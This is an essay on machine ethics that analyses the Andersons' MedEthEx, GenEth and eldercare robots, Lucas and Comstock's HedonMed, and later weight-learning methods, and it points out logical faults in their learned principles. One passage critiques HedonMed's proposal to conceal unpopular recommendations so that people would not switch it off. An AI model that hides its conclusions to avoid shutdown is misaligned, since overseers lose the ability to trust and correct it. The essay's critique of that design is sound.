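Vanderelst and Winfield designed their robot to follow a fixed ranking of rules, but Ross thought moral duties have no such ranking. A promise to meet a friend for coffee should give way to helping an injured cyclist, but a promise to drive someone to hospital shouldn't give way to every small kindness along the route. Anderson and colleagues regard four of Ross's seven duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude and justice) as Kantian in spirit. Justice here means treating people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and any rights they have. Beneficence and nonmaleficence come from utilitarianism, but Ross separated them so that doing harm could count for more than failing to do good, which lets his theory avoid the conclusion that a doctor may kill one person to save five. The duty of self-improvement preserves what is reasonable in ethical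 egoism, since people owe themselves something they don't owe to others. Ross allowed that the list might change.

Ross gave no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. The university lecture notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* quote his instruction to study the situation until one forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the others. This may describe what thoughtful people do, but nobody can program it as it stands.

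The Andersons and Armen proposed to learn the missing procedure from examples. They took the idea from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a way of finding ethical principles by going back and forth between principles and particular cases. In their version, an ethicist collects dilemmas in which duties conflict but experts agree on the answer. A learning program looks for a principle that gives the agreed answer in all of them. The ethicist then tries the principle on further cases, and if it gives an answer that ethicists reject, the program revises the principle.

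Rawls's method also lets people correct their judgements. Someone who finds that a judgement conflicts with an attractive principle may decide that the judgement was a prejudice. The team's program cannot do this, because it treats the experts' answers as fixed and changes only the principle.

### W.D. and numerical weights

W.D. was the team's first attempt to make Ross's theory computable. Accounts of how it did so are confusing. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) report in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that the team built W.D. with inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from positive and negative examples. They describe the team's two later systems as giving each duty a weight and choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum, but also say that all three systems learned logical rules for preferring one action to another. Weighted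 sums and learned rules can give different answers.

In its 2006 article, the team rejects linear weights as not expressive enough and cites the 2005 paper on Jeremy and W.D. for that judgement. The team had therefore rejected weights by the time it published W.D., which fits the report that W.D. learned rules. The weighted sum probably belongs to an earlier stage of the project.

A weighted sum would have been simple to program. If dᵢ is the degree to which an action satisfies or violates duty i, and wᵢ is the weight of that duty, the action's score is:

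score = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Suppose clearing the gutters scores 2 for fidelity and −2 for gratitude, helping the friend scores the reverse, and the two are equal in every other respect. The woman should then go to her parents if fidelity has the greater weight, and to her friend if gratitude does. The program would learn by adjusting the weights until its answers matched the ethicist's.

Weights of this kind fix how much one duty counts against another in every situation. Anderson and colleagues objected that nobody knew whether duties are related so simply. For example, if one duty outranks a second and the second outranks a third, it was unclear whether the first must outrank the third. It was also unclear whether some groups of duties behave differently from others. Logical rules leave more of these possibilities open. Ethicists can also read the rules, and a program can check them for contradictions.

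### A patient refuses treatment

The team described its next program, MedEthEx, in much more detail. The program deals with one dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker recommended, it advises the worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment on the patient is not an option.

MedEthEx uses a theory with fewer duties than Ross's, taken from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of biomedical ethics. The theory keeps Ross's duties of beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, and adds respect for autonomy. The team chose medicine partly because its ethicists agree more often than those in other fields, and partly because health workers usually know enough to judge how strongly each duty applies. Justice has no role in this dilemma, so only the other three duties apply.

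Much depends on whether a patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous. To be so, the patient must understand their condition and what will probably happen without treatment. They must also be free enough from outside pressure, such as insistent relatives or lack of money, and from internal obstacles, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear.

Each action gets a value for each duty:

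| Value | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prevents severe harm | Improves quality of life a lot | Accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| 1 | Prevents some harm | Improves it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Makes no difference to harm | Neither action improves it | Not used |
| −1 | Allows some preventable harm | Gives up some improvement | Tries again |
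| −2 | Allows severe preventable harm | Gives up a large improvement | Not used |

Users answer questions about the patient, and an interface based on ethicists' knowledge converts the answers into these numbers.

The team trained the program on four cases. In the first, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The correct answer is to accept his refusal, even though he will probably die, because his decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

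The second patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medicine that would only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it.

In the third case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months with relatively little pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The doctor should try again. The doctor should also try again in the fourth case, where a man refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large noncancerous growth from his face. Years of rejection have left him resigned to being an outcast. The doctor believes that he is refusing because he is depressed and that surgery could transform his life.

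The table gives the values in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column contains the duty differentials, which are the values for the correct action minus those for the other action.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Correct answer | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2. Virus | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
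| 3. Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. Facial growth | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

These cases show why linear weights fail. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. A weighted sum gives the correct answer in case 3 only if n + b is greater than a, and in case 1 only if 3a is greater than 4(n + b). Both conditions can hold only if 3a is greater than 4a, which is impossible if respecting autonomy counts in an action's favour at all. With equal weights, trying again in case 1 scores 3 and accepting scores −2, so the program would recommend that the doctor keep pressing the man with the infection.

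The scoring scale is part of the problem. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would give the answers the team wanted in every version of this dilemma. But the 8 would only ensure that nothing can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal, and a logical rule can express that directly.

### Four clauses

MedEthEx learns a relation called supersedes(A, B), which is true when action A is ethically preferable to action B. The four training cases are positive examples. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs of its differentials and produces a negative example. The learning program searches for a set of logical rules, called clauses, that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

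Each clause sets a lowest permitted value for each of the three differentials. A limit of −4 has no effect, because no differential can be lower. An action is preferable if it satisfies any one of the four clauses:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

The program built each clause around the training case with the same number, making the limits as loose as the negative examples allowed. Clause 2, for instance, sets a lower limit of −1 on nonmaleficence to exclude (−2, −2, 2), the reverse of the chemotherapy case. It sets a lower limit of −3 on beneficence to exclude (0, −4, 2), the reverse of the facial growth case. A lower limit of −1 on autonomy excludes the other two negative examples. When several clauses were possible, the program used one that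 restricted as few duties as possible.

Under the clauses, a health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or give up a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

The dilemma has 18 possible versions (3 × 3 × 2), because the harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the possible improvement can be absent, moderate or large, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. The health worker should accept the refusal in eleven of them. Clause 1 covers the nine in which the refusal is fully autonomous, and clause 2 covers the two in which it is not fully autonomous but no harm and at most a moderate improvement is at stake. The health worker should try again in the other seven. Clause 3 covers the six in which a refusal that is not fully autonomous would lead to harm,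 and clause 4 covers the facial growth case.

Suppose a woman refuses tablets for high blood pressure because she mistakes them for a drug that once made her ill. Going without them would do her some harm, but taking them wouldn't make her feel any better. Trying again to persuade her has the values (1, 0, −1) and accepting her refusal has (−1, 0, 1), so the differentials in favour of trying again are (2, 0, −2). These satisfy clause 3, though they fail clauses 1 and 2 because of autonomy and clause 4 because of beneficence. The reverse differentials, (−2, 0, 2), satisfy none of the clauses, so MedEthEx recommends trying again. If someone corrects her mistake and she still refuses, the differentials in favour of accepting become (−2, 0, 3), which satisfy clause 1, so MedEthEx recommends accepting her refusal.

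### What four examples can establish

The four training cases don't show that nonmaleficence carries more weight than beneficence, though Anderson and colleagues took the learned principle as support for Ross's view that it does. A rule that treats the two duties as equals also gives the right answer in all four cases. It accepts any fully autonomous refusal, as in the antibiotic case. For other refusals, it adds the differentials for nonmaleficence and beneficence and recommends trying again when the total is at least 4. The total is 4 in the chemotherapy and facial growth cases and 2 in the virus case.

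The two principles disagree about the woman with the tablets. Her total is only 2, so the alternative rule accepts her refusal. No training case has harm at stake without possible improvement, so the experts' four answers don't show which principle is better. MedEthEx produced its principle because of the form of its clauses and its bias toward restricting few duties. That principle may well be better, but someone would have to judge cases like hers to establish that.

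The evidence for an expert consensus is also limited. The team took its answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, whose views it describes as reflecting a general consensus. The article doesn't report a survey of ethicists or a separate check of the 14 answers the program had not been given. So the experiment shows that a program can find a short, readable principle that fits a few judgements and extend it to similar cases, but it is weaker evidence that ethicists would accept the program's answers in those cases.

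The user also makes the most important judgement before the program runs. If a doctor regards the religious patient's belief as an irrational fear, accepting the patient's refusal scores 1 for autonomy instead of 2. The differentials in favour of trying again are then (4, 4, −2), so clause 3 applies and the program gives the doctor the opposite advice.

The principle has a different problem outside the 18 versions of the dilemma. The team hoped to find out whether it would work for other dilemmas involving the same duties. Each of the three differentials can take nine values from −4 to 4, so there are 729 possible combinations. Suppose two treatments are equally safe, but the first would improve the patient's life slightly more and fit her wishes slightly better. The first treatment's differentials, (0, 1, 1), satisfy clause 2, so it is preferable. But the second treatment's differentials,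 (0, −1, −1), also satisfy clause 2. Each treatment therefore supersedes the other, even though the first is better in two respects and worse in none.

This happens in 151 of the 729 combinations, about a fifth. None of the program's training examples had small differences in autonomy, so its rule allowed a preference in either direction in those cases. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that clause 2 was somewhat speculative and expected to tighten it if a negative case turned up. The team itself required an ethical theory to be consistent, and a program could have found a negative case without an ethicist by testing every combination against its reverse.

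Anderson and Anderson quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest." Clause 2 is a good example. The principle is so plausible in English that few readers would look for a contradiction, but anyone can find one in the clauses with a little arithmetic.

### A utilitarian alternative

A more basic objection is that the experts' intuitions should not be the standard, and Hooker and Kim also reject using them this way. Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, respond to EthEl, a medication-reminder robot for which the Andersons used the same principle. They agree that a care machine should begin with something like Ross's duties, but doubt the Andersons' reasons for thinking it should keep them.

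One of those reasons was that Ross's theory allows for needed exceptions. Lucas and Comstock suspect that this begs the question. People do make exceptions to moral rules, but an ethical theory should help decide whether they are right to do so. If the Andersons assume from the start that the usual exceptions are justified, they can't then argue for Ross's theory on the grounds that it permits them.

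Lucas and Comstock prefer the satisficing version of hedonistic act utilitarianism. They imagine a program called HedonMed that would find all the actions with good enough expected welfare and choose any one of them. When it lacked time or information, it would follow rules of thumb that generally lead to good results. This two-level scheme comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Suppose a hospice patient's relatives disagree about whether morphine will spoil his last days or relieve his pain and fear. If nobody can establish who is right, HedonMed might rely on the rule that people need not endure unnecessary suffering. It would keep calculating and replace the rule's answer once it had a better one.

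HedonMed would give weight to autonomy because a sense of control contributes to happiness. It would accept most refusals but override a patient in the rare cases where welfare required it. It seems likely to override the man refusing the antibiotic.

The question-begging charge against MedEthEx has some merit, because the system can't test the expert intuitions it was trained to reproduce. But Lucas and Comstock's main argument is open to a similar charge. Its first premise is that humans have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and they acknowledge that they begin by assuming that consequences determine what is right. Anyone who thinks the religious patient has a right to refuse will reject that assumption.

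HedonMed also depends on opinion more than its design suggests. It would start with values taken from experts, and would withhold any recommendation so unpopular that people would switch the system off. Lucas and Comstock present this as sensitivity to its surroundings. But their paper begins with the need to earn patients' trust, and patients might reasonably distrust a machine that conceals its conclusions to avoid being switched off.

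They also wrongly describe EthEl as adding up the three duty values for each action and choosing the action with the larger total. That is the equal-weights procedure, which gives the wrong answer about the antibiotic. They did not build HedonMed, and they concede that the technology for it did not yet exist.

### A network without principles

MedEthEx and HedonMed both depend on explicit principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini asked whether a machine needs any. Philosophers called particularists think that moral competence consists of judging each case on its own features rather than applying principles. An early paper by Guarini on the subject, *Particularism and Generalism*, appeared in the same 2005 AAAI collection as the account of W.D.

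Guarini trained a simple recurrent network, a neural network that takes in a description piece by piece and retains some information about the earlier pieces, to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable. The descriptions were of people killing others or allowing them to die, with various motives and consequences. After training, the network gave plausible answers to many new cases. This gave some support to particularism, since it showed that a system can generalise from moral examples without being given moral principles.

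Guarini nevertheless concluded that principles are needed. An agent that can't question the cases it was trained on will be reliable only if its designers made no mistakes. People often reconsider a judgement by stating a rule, noticing that two of their judgements don't fit it, and deciding which one to give up. He doubted that a machine could do this without representing rules in some form.

His argument supports the Andersons' choice of readable clauses, but it also shows that MedEthEx is limited because it treats its training answers as true and can't reconsider them. An ethicist who dislikes clause 3, by contrast, can trace it to the chemotherapy case and reconsider the answer given there.

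### Estimating the weights of reasons

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) bring back numerical weights in a more flexible form. They attach weights to particular facts instead of whole duties, and allow one fact to change the weight of another. Their approach comes from a widely held account in moral philosophy, which compares the reasons for and against an action to weights in the two pans of a scale.

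In their example, a man has promised his mother to eat a piece of cake, and his hungry niece is looking at it. His promise and the pleasure he would get are each reasons of weight 2 to eat the cake. The niece's hunger is a reason of weight 3 to give it to her, and her pleasure is another of weight 2. But she stole a toy earlier that day, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her. Eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so he should eat it.

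Then he learns two more things. His mother releases him from the promise, which reduces its weight to 0. Alcaraz and colleagues call a fact that does this an undercutter. The niece also sincerely regrets the theft, and this is an attenuator, a fact that makes a reason weaker without cancelling it. With a weight of 2, it reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away 4, so he should give it to her. (There are also amplifiers, which make a reason stronger.)

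This structure can handle the dilemma that linear weights could not. Suppose a patient's full autonomy undercuts every reason for pressing them to change their mind. If the patient's wishes have a weight of 3, moderate and large improvements have weights of 2 and 4, and moderate and severe harms have weights of 4 and 5, then adding up the remaining reasons gives MedEthEx's answer in all 18 versions. But this may not be the right way to think about the antibiotic case, because it implies that the man's death is no longer any reason to try again. His doctor might think it is still a strong reason, but one that something else outweighs.

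Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by selection and random change. An expert must first specify which facts matter, which options they support or oppose, and which facts modify others. The algorithm starts with ten lists of weights, all set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. It scores each list by the number of training cases in which it identifies exactly the right permissible options. Lists with higher scores are more likely to survive. Some lists exchange sections, and the algorithm replaces randomly chosen weights with new values. It repeats this process for 100 rounds.

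The tests used artificial data. The researchers generated a random network of facts with known weights, drew 500 cases from it, each with five options, and worked out which options were permissible. They then hid the weights, trained the algorithm on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. They tried four formulas for combining the weights, and compared the learned weights with a setting in which every weight stayed at 2.5. With 50 relevant facts, the average accuracy was as follows:

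| Formula | Learned weights | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| First mixed formula | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Second mixed formula | 94.6% | 72.5% |

With the additive formula, accuracy was still well above 80% when the number of facts rose to 100.

The right-hand column shows that a program told which facts count for and against each option, but not how important they are, already gets about 60 to 70% of cases right. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to learning the weights, but their own figures imply only 22 to 28. Most of the accuracy comes from specifying which facts count for and against each option, which an expert would have to do by hand in a real application.

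The method also handled bad data surprisingly well. Even when each training answer had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one, average accuracy stayed above 90% with all four formulas. With inductive logic programming, somebody would first have to remove contradictions from the data. Random errors are relatively harmless, though, because they don't push the weights in any particular direction. If ethicists share a prejudice, they will all make the same mistake, and the algorithm would learn it too.

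A larger limitation is that the test data came from the same kind of model that the algorithm was trying to fit. The results show that the algorithm can recover hidden weights if moral reasons combine as the model assumes, but not whether they do. Alcaraz and colleagues say that they have not tested the system on real data and that it is not ready for any real application. They also say that GenEth, the Andersons' later and more general learning system, has the advantage of producing principles in a logical language, while their own method produces only numbers.

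*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) cites MedEthEx. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a reason-based architecture for ethical AI and cites the method of Alcaraz and colleagues. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Knoks and Slavkovik apply the philosophy of reasons to agents that learn from rewards.

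They distinguish a right action from a fitting response. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying does the right thing for a good reason. Someone who gives the same amount because most of the doctors have brown eyes performs the same action for an irrelevant reason. A program could likewise match the experts on every training case while relying on irrelevant facts. If the program uses weighted reasons, an inspector can at least check whether an irrelevant fact has a large weight, whereas the only justification available for a reward-trained agent's choice is that it maximised the reward.

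## From medical advice to a robot that acts

MedEthEx gives its advice once, to a health worker who has described the patient and can ignore the answer. A robot that chooses its own behaviour has nobody to describe the situation, so it has to work out the duty values from its sensors and earlier instructions. These values change while the robot waits, so it has to keep comparing its options. It usually has more than two, and nobody reviews its choice before it acts.

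### When to remind and when to tell the doctor

The Andersons began with a problem close to MedEthEx's. EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", is a program that determines when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor, that the patient hasn't taken it. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) list three duties for the robot: to ensure that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing it could cause, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom they assume to be a competent adult. Reminding too often or notifying too soon can violate the third duty.

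The overseer enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable), and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses this information to calculate how fast the duty levels should change, then adjusts the levels for each action as time passes.

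Suppose the levels change at a steady rate and considerable harm counts as 2. If missing a painkiller does its full harm after eight hours, the harm level reaches 1 after four hours. If missing a heart drug does the same harm in two hours, the level reaches 1 after one hour. Missing a vitamin tablet that offers only a little benefit does no harm, so its harm level stays at 0. The robot reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to not reminding, but it notifies the overseeing doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. It would therefore notify the doctor about the heart drug much sooner than about the painkiller, and it would never do so for the vitamin.

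The Andersons put the program on a NAO, the same model of small humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield used later. It could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk, and email the overseer. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions, though it had only a few actions to choose from.

It used the principle that a care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. MedEthEx also required that the refusal not be fully autonomous, so it advises the doctor of the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons to accept his refusal. The robot lacks that condition, and none of its inputs concerns the man's reasons, so it would keep challenging him and then email the doctor. The robot can't force him to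 take anything, and the doctor can ask him why he refused, but a competent adult might still reasonably object to a machine that reports his decisions.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine a more capable EthEl working in a care home. It leaves its charger when its batteries are full and goes around offering help, but breaks off to fetch a nurse for a resident in distress. Later it reminds a man to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He is talking with someone and puts off taking it, which EthEl accepts because little is at stake yet. When he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, EthEl reminds him again, gets no answer, and tells a nurse. The Andersons stress that the robot uses the principle to choose the best action in each situation, so the principle can lead it to help someone as well as stop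 it from doing something wrong.

### GenEth and the missing list of duties

For MedEthEx, the team took the duties from a textbook and fixed the scales in advance. A robot that drives or searches for survivors needs other duties, and no textbook lists them. GenEth, a program that Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe as a general ethical dilemma analyzer, starts without any duties and builds up the list in a dialogue with an ethicist.

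The ethicist first enters a dilemma and its two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist gives the better action, the ethically relevant features, and the degree to which each feature is present or absent in each action. GenEth infers a duty to maximize each new feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimize each new feature that is present in the worse action or absent from the better one.

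This rule needs supervision, because the better action in a dilemma often has an ethical drawback. If the first case is one where a car should overrule its driver, only the worse action respects the driver's autonomy. The rule, applied literally, then produces a duty to minimize respect for autonomy. A careful ethicist would notice this mistake, because GenEth shows the features and duties for each case for the ethicist to confirm.

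New duties also come from contradictions. Suppose the ethicist has entered only speed and autonomy as features and says that a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, but then says that it should not if the driver is speeding to a hospital. If the two cases have the same values, GenEth cannot accept both answers. The ethicist has to name a feature that separates them, such as preventing harm to the passenger, or widen a scale so that the cases differ in degree. This improves on MedEthEx because the ethicist has to state what makes the difference.

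The Andersons used six cases and five duties in their worked example, which concerns whether an automated system should take over from a driver. The table lists the duty differentials in favour of the better action, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

| Case | Better action | Differentials |
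|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with another car close behind | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
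| 5. Driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and isn't braking | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

GenEth learns clauses by the method MedEthEx used, raising lower limits until they exclude every reversed case. After case 1, the rule needs only one limit, so an action is preferable if its differential for autonomy is at least −1. Case 2 breaks this rule, because leaving the drifting driver in control has an autonomy differential of 2 and would count as preferable. GenEth adds a limit of −1 for staying in lane, which excludes the wrong answer but doesn't allow the right one. It then adds a second clause that makes an action preferable if its differential for staying in lane is at least 1. Case 3 already fits the rule, so GenEth leaves it unchanged.

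After all six cases there are five clauses. An action is preferable if it meets any one of them:

- It is better by at least 1 at staying in lane.
- It is better by at least 1 at preventing collisions.
- It is better by at least 1 at preventing imminent harm.
- It is better by at least 1 at keeping to the speed limit, and worse by no more than 1 at preventing imminent harm.
- It is worse by no more than 1 at each of staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

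Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and all the system can do is steer the car back. Taking control scores 2 more for staying in lane and 2 less for preventing harm than leaving the driver in control. With these scores, taking control meets the first clause of the principle and leaving the driver in control meets the third. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, so the principle provides no basis for choosing the one that avoids the child.

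One more case would fix this by making GenEth add a harm limit to the first clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything a driving system might do, and GenEth can suggest what kind of case to try next. But someone still has to think of the case involving the child, which is easy to miss because the clause about lanes looks harmless in a list.

### Five ethicists and 28 questions

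Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. In the Andersons' version, ethicists and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicists'. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%.

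One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so leaving out the ethicist lowers the rate of agreement to 85%. On a question with two options, random answers would match the program's half the time.

Of the 28 questions, 17 came from the cases used to train GenEth. It is certain to reproduce those answers, so these questions test only whether other ethicists share the judgements used in training. MedEthEx had no such evidence. Only the 11 new questions test how well GenEth's principles extend to other cases. The overall rate would be the same if the outside ethicists had accepted every training answer and only 61% of GenEth's answers to the new questions.

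Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, which they take to show a consensus. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions drew two disagreements. On those six, the outside ethicists were evenly divided, and the project's ethicist created the majority by agreeing with the program. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. By that standard, the program should have left about a fifth of the test questions undecided.

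The most disputed domain was refusal of treatment, which the team had chosen because medical ethicists tend to agree about it. Anderson and Anderson reply that autonomous systems are unlikely to work in such a sensitive area, and that clearer wording would improve the results. Clearer wording might help if some ethicists had pictured a different patient from the one the program's numbers described. For the same reason, a high score would not show that a robot could get those numbers right by itself.

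### Ranking every action

The later eldercare robot has to get the numbers itself. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presents it in both simulated and physical form. The robot applies a learned principle to everything it does, rather than answering one question about medicine. The Andersons think that even staying awake instead of going into sleep mode is an ethical choice, because it uses energy and wears out the machine. In the interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson says that a robot that works this way doesn't have to recognize which situations are ethical ones, because there is always a better or worse thing to do and so the principle always applies.

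*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes in full how the robot works. The robot has ten perceptions, each either true or false, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". It can charge itself, remind the patient, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn that it will notify the overseer, notify the overseer, or go to a place where it can look for tasks. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, converts the perceptions into a value for each of seven duties under each action. The robot then uses the principle to sort the actions and carries out the top one. It can repeat this about ten times a second.

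Suppose it is time for the medicine, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The decision tree gives these values, where 1 means the action satisfies the duty to some degree and −1 means the action violates it. The values for the other two duties, to avoid leaving the patient without interaction and to prevent long immobility, are 0 for every action.

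| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up the rows would leave charging, warning and seeking a task tied at −1, but two of the ten clauses in the robot's principle are enough to rank warning first.

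The robot subtracts the row for seeking a task from the row for warning and gets (0, 1, 2, −2, −1). Clause 7 requires an action to be better by at least 1 at preventing harm and no worse at preventing immobility. It allows the action to be worse by up to 1 at keeping commitments and by up to 2 at doing good, and it sets no effective limit on the other duties. Warning meets these conditions, with its −2 for doing good exactly at the limit. The reverse differentials, (0, −1, −2, 2, 1), satisfy none of the ten clauses, so warning ranks above seeking a task. Clause 7 also ranks warning above charging.

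Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, where warning is better by 1. Warning therefore satisfies clause 5, which requires an action to be at least as good as the alternative on every duty except readiness, where it may be worse by up to 1. The complete order is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind.

Reminding ranks last because the robot has already done it. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a different moment, when reminding ranks first because it satisfies the duty to keep commitments and the other five actions violate it. The ranking changes without any change to the principle because the decision tree supplies different numbers.

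Much of the ethical judgment therefore depends on the decision tree. The tree generalizes from examples by the project's ethicist, and because ten true-or-false perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, it has to cover many that the examples don't. The earlier robot had information about how much harm a missed dose could do, but none of the ten perceptions records this, so a patient who refuses a vitamin and one who refuses a heart drug produce the same table.

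Sorting also needs a consistent order. If one action beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must beat the third. Anderson and Anderson say their principles have this property, but the ten clauses don't guarantee it. Suppose a robot with a low battery can visit residents (−2 for readiness, 1 for doing good), stand by (0 and 0) or charge (2 and −1), and nothing else differs. Visiting beats standing by, because clause 4 lets a gain of 1 in doing good outweigh a loss of up to 3 in readiness. Standing by beats charging for the same reason. But charging beats visiting, because clause 9 lets a gain of 3 or more in readiness outweigh a loss of up to 2 in doing good, so every action loses to one of the others.

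Standing by is not among the robot's six actions, so it may never encounter this circle. Michael Anderson says in the interview that when duties are closely matched, a machine can choose either action once time runs out. That is sensible for a tie and would have helped Winfield's robot when it hesitated between two others in danger, but it doesn't help with a circle, which is a fault in the principle. As with MedEthEx, a program could search for such faults, preferably before the robot works with patients.

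### Explaining the choice

The first version of this robot could rank its actions but not explain the ranking, because the reasons were implicit in the decision tree and the clauses. Liao and colleagues made the reasons explicit using formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as arguments that attack one another. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument that its consequences are acceptable and the robot should therefore do it. If a clause makes another action preferable, that action and the clause together form an attack on the argument. The robot may accept an argument that nothing attacks, or one whose attackers are defeated.

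After the patient's refusal, reminding and engaging satisfy no duty, and there are no arguments for them. The argument for warning attacks the arguments for charging, notifying and seeking a task, and no argument attacks it. The explanation for warning is that preventing some harm overrides equally large violations of the duties to do good and to respect autonomy. The explanation for not charging is that, under clause 7, preventing harm matters more than staying ready, even if it violates autonomy to some degree. This explanation leaves out the duty to do good because warning and charging violate it equally.

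These explanations can be trusted to cite the clauses that actually produced the ranking, unlike plausible reasons that a program invents afterwards. But a patient might still ask why anyone should accept clause 7, or why a warning counts as preventing harm when he has good reasons for refusing. The answer to the first question lies in the training cases. GenEth's screen already links each case to a clause, but Liao and colleagues left including those links in the robot's explanations to future work. The answer to the second lies in the decision tree, which their explanations do not justify.

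They extended the method to the robot's perceptions, which the earlier version had treated as facts. For example, the sensors might report that the battery is low, fully charged and faulty. A low reading counts against a full one, but a full reading counts against a low one only if the battery is working normally. Because the battery is reported as faulty, the robot concludes that it is low. The robot can defend this conclusion in the same way as a choice of action.

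### The Andersons' later view

The project site, Machine Ethics, lists two later lines of work, one on bringing public opinion into policy decisions (from 2020) and one on computational ethics (from 2022). In the second, the Andersons and a large group of co-authors proposed a framework for combining the study of human moral judgement with AI ethics. The framework centres on a computational version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the method that had inspired the Andersons' way of learning a principle from cases.

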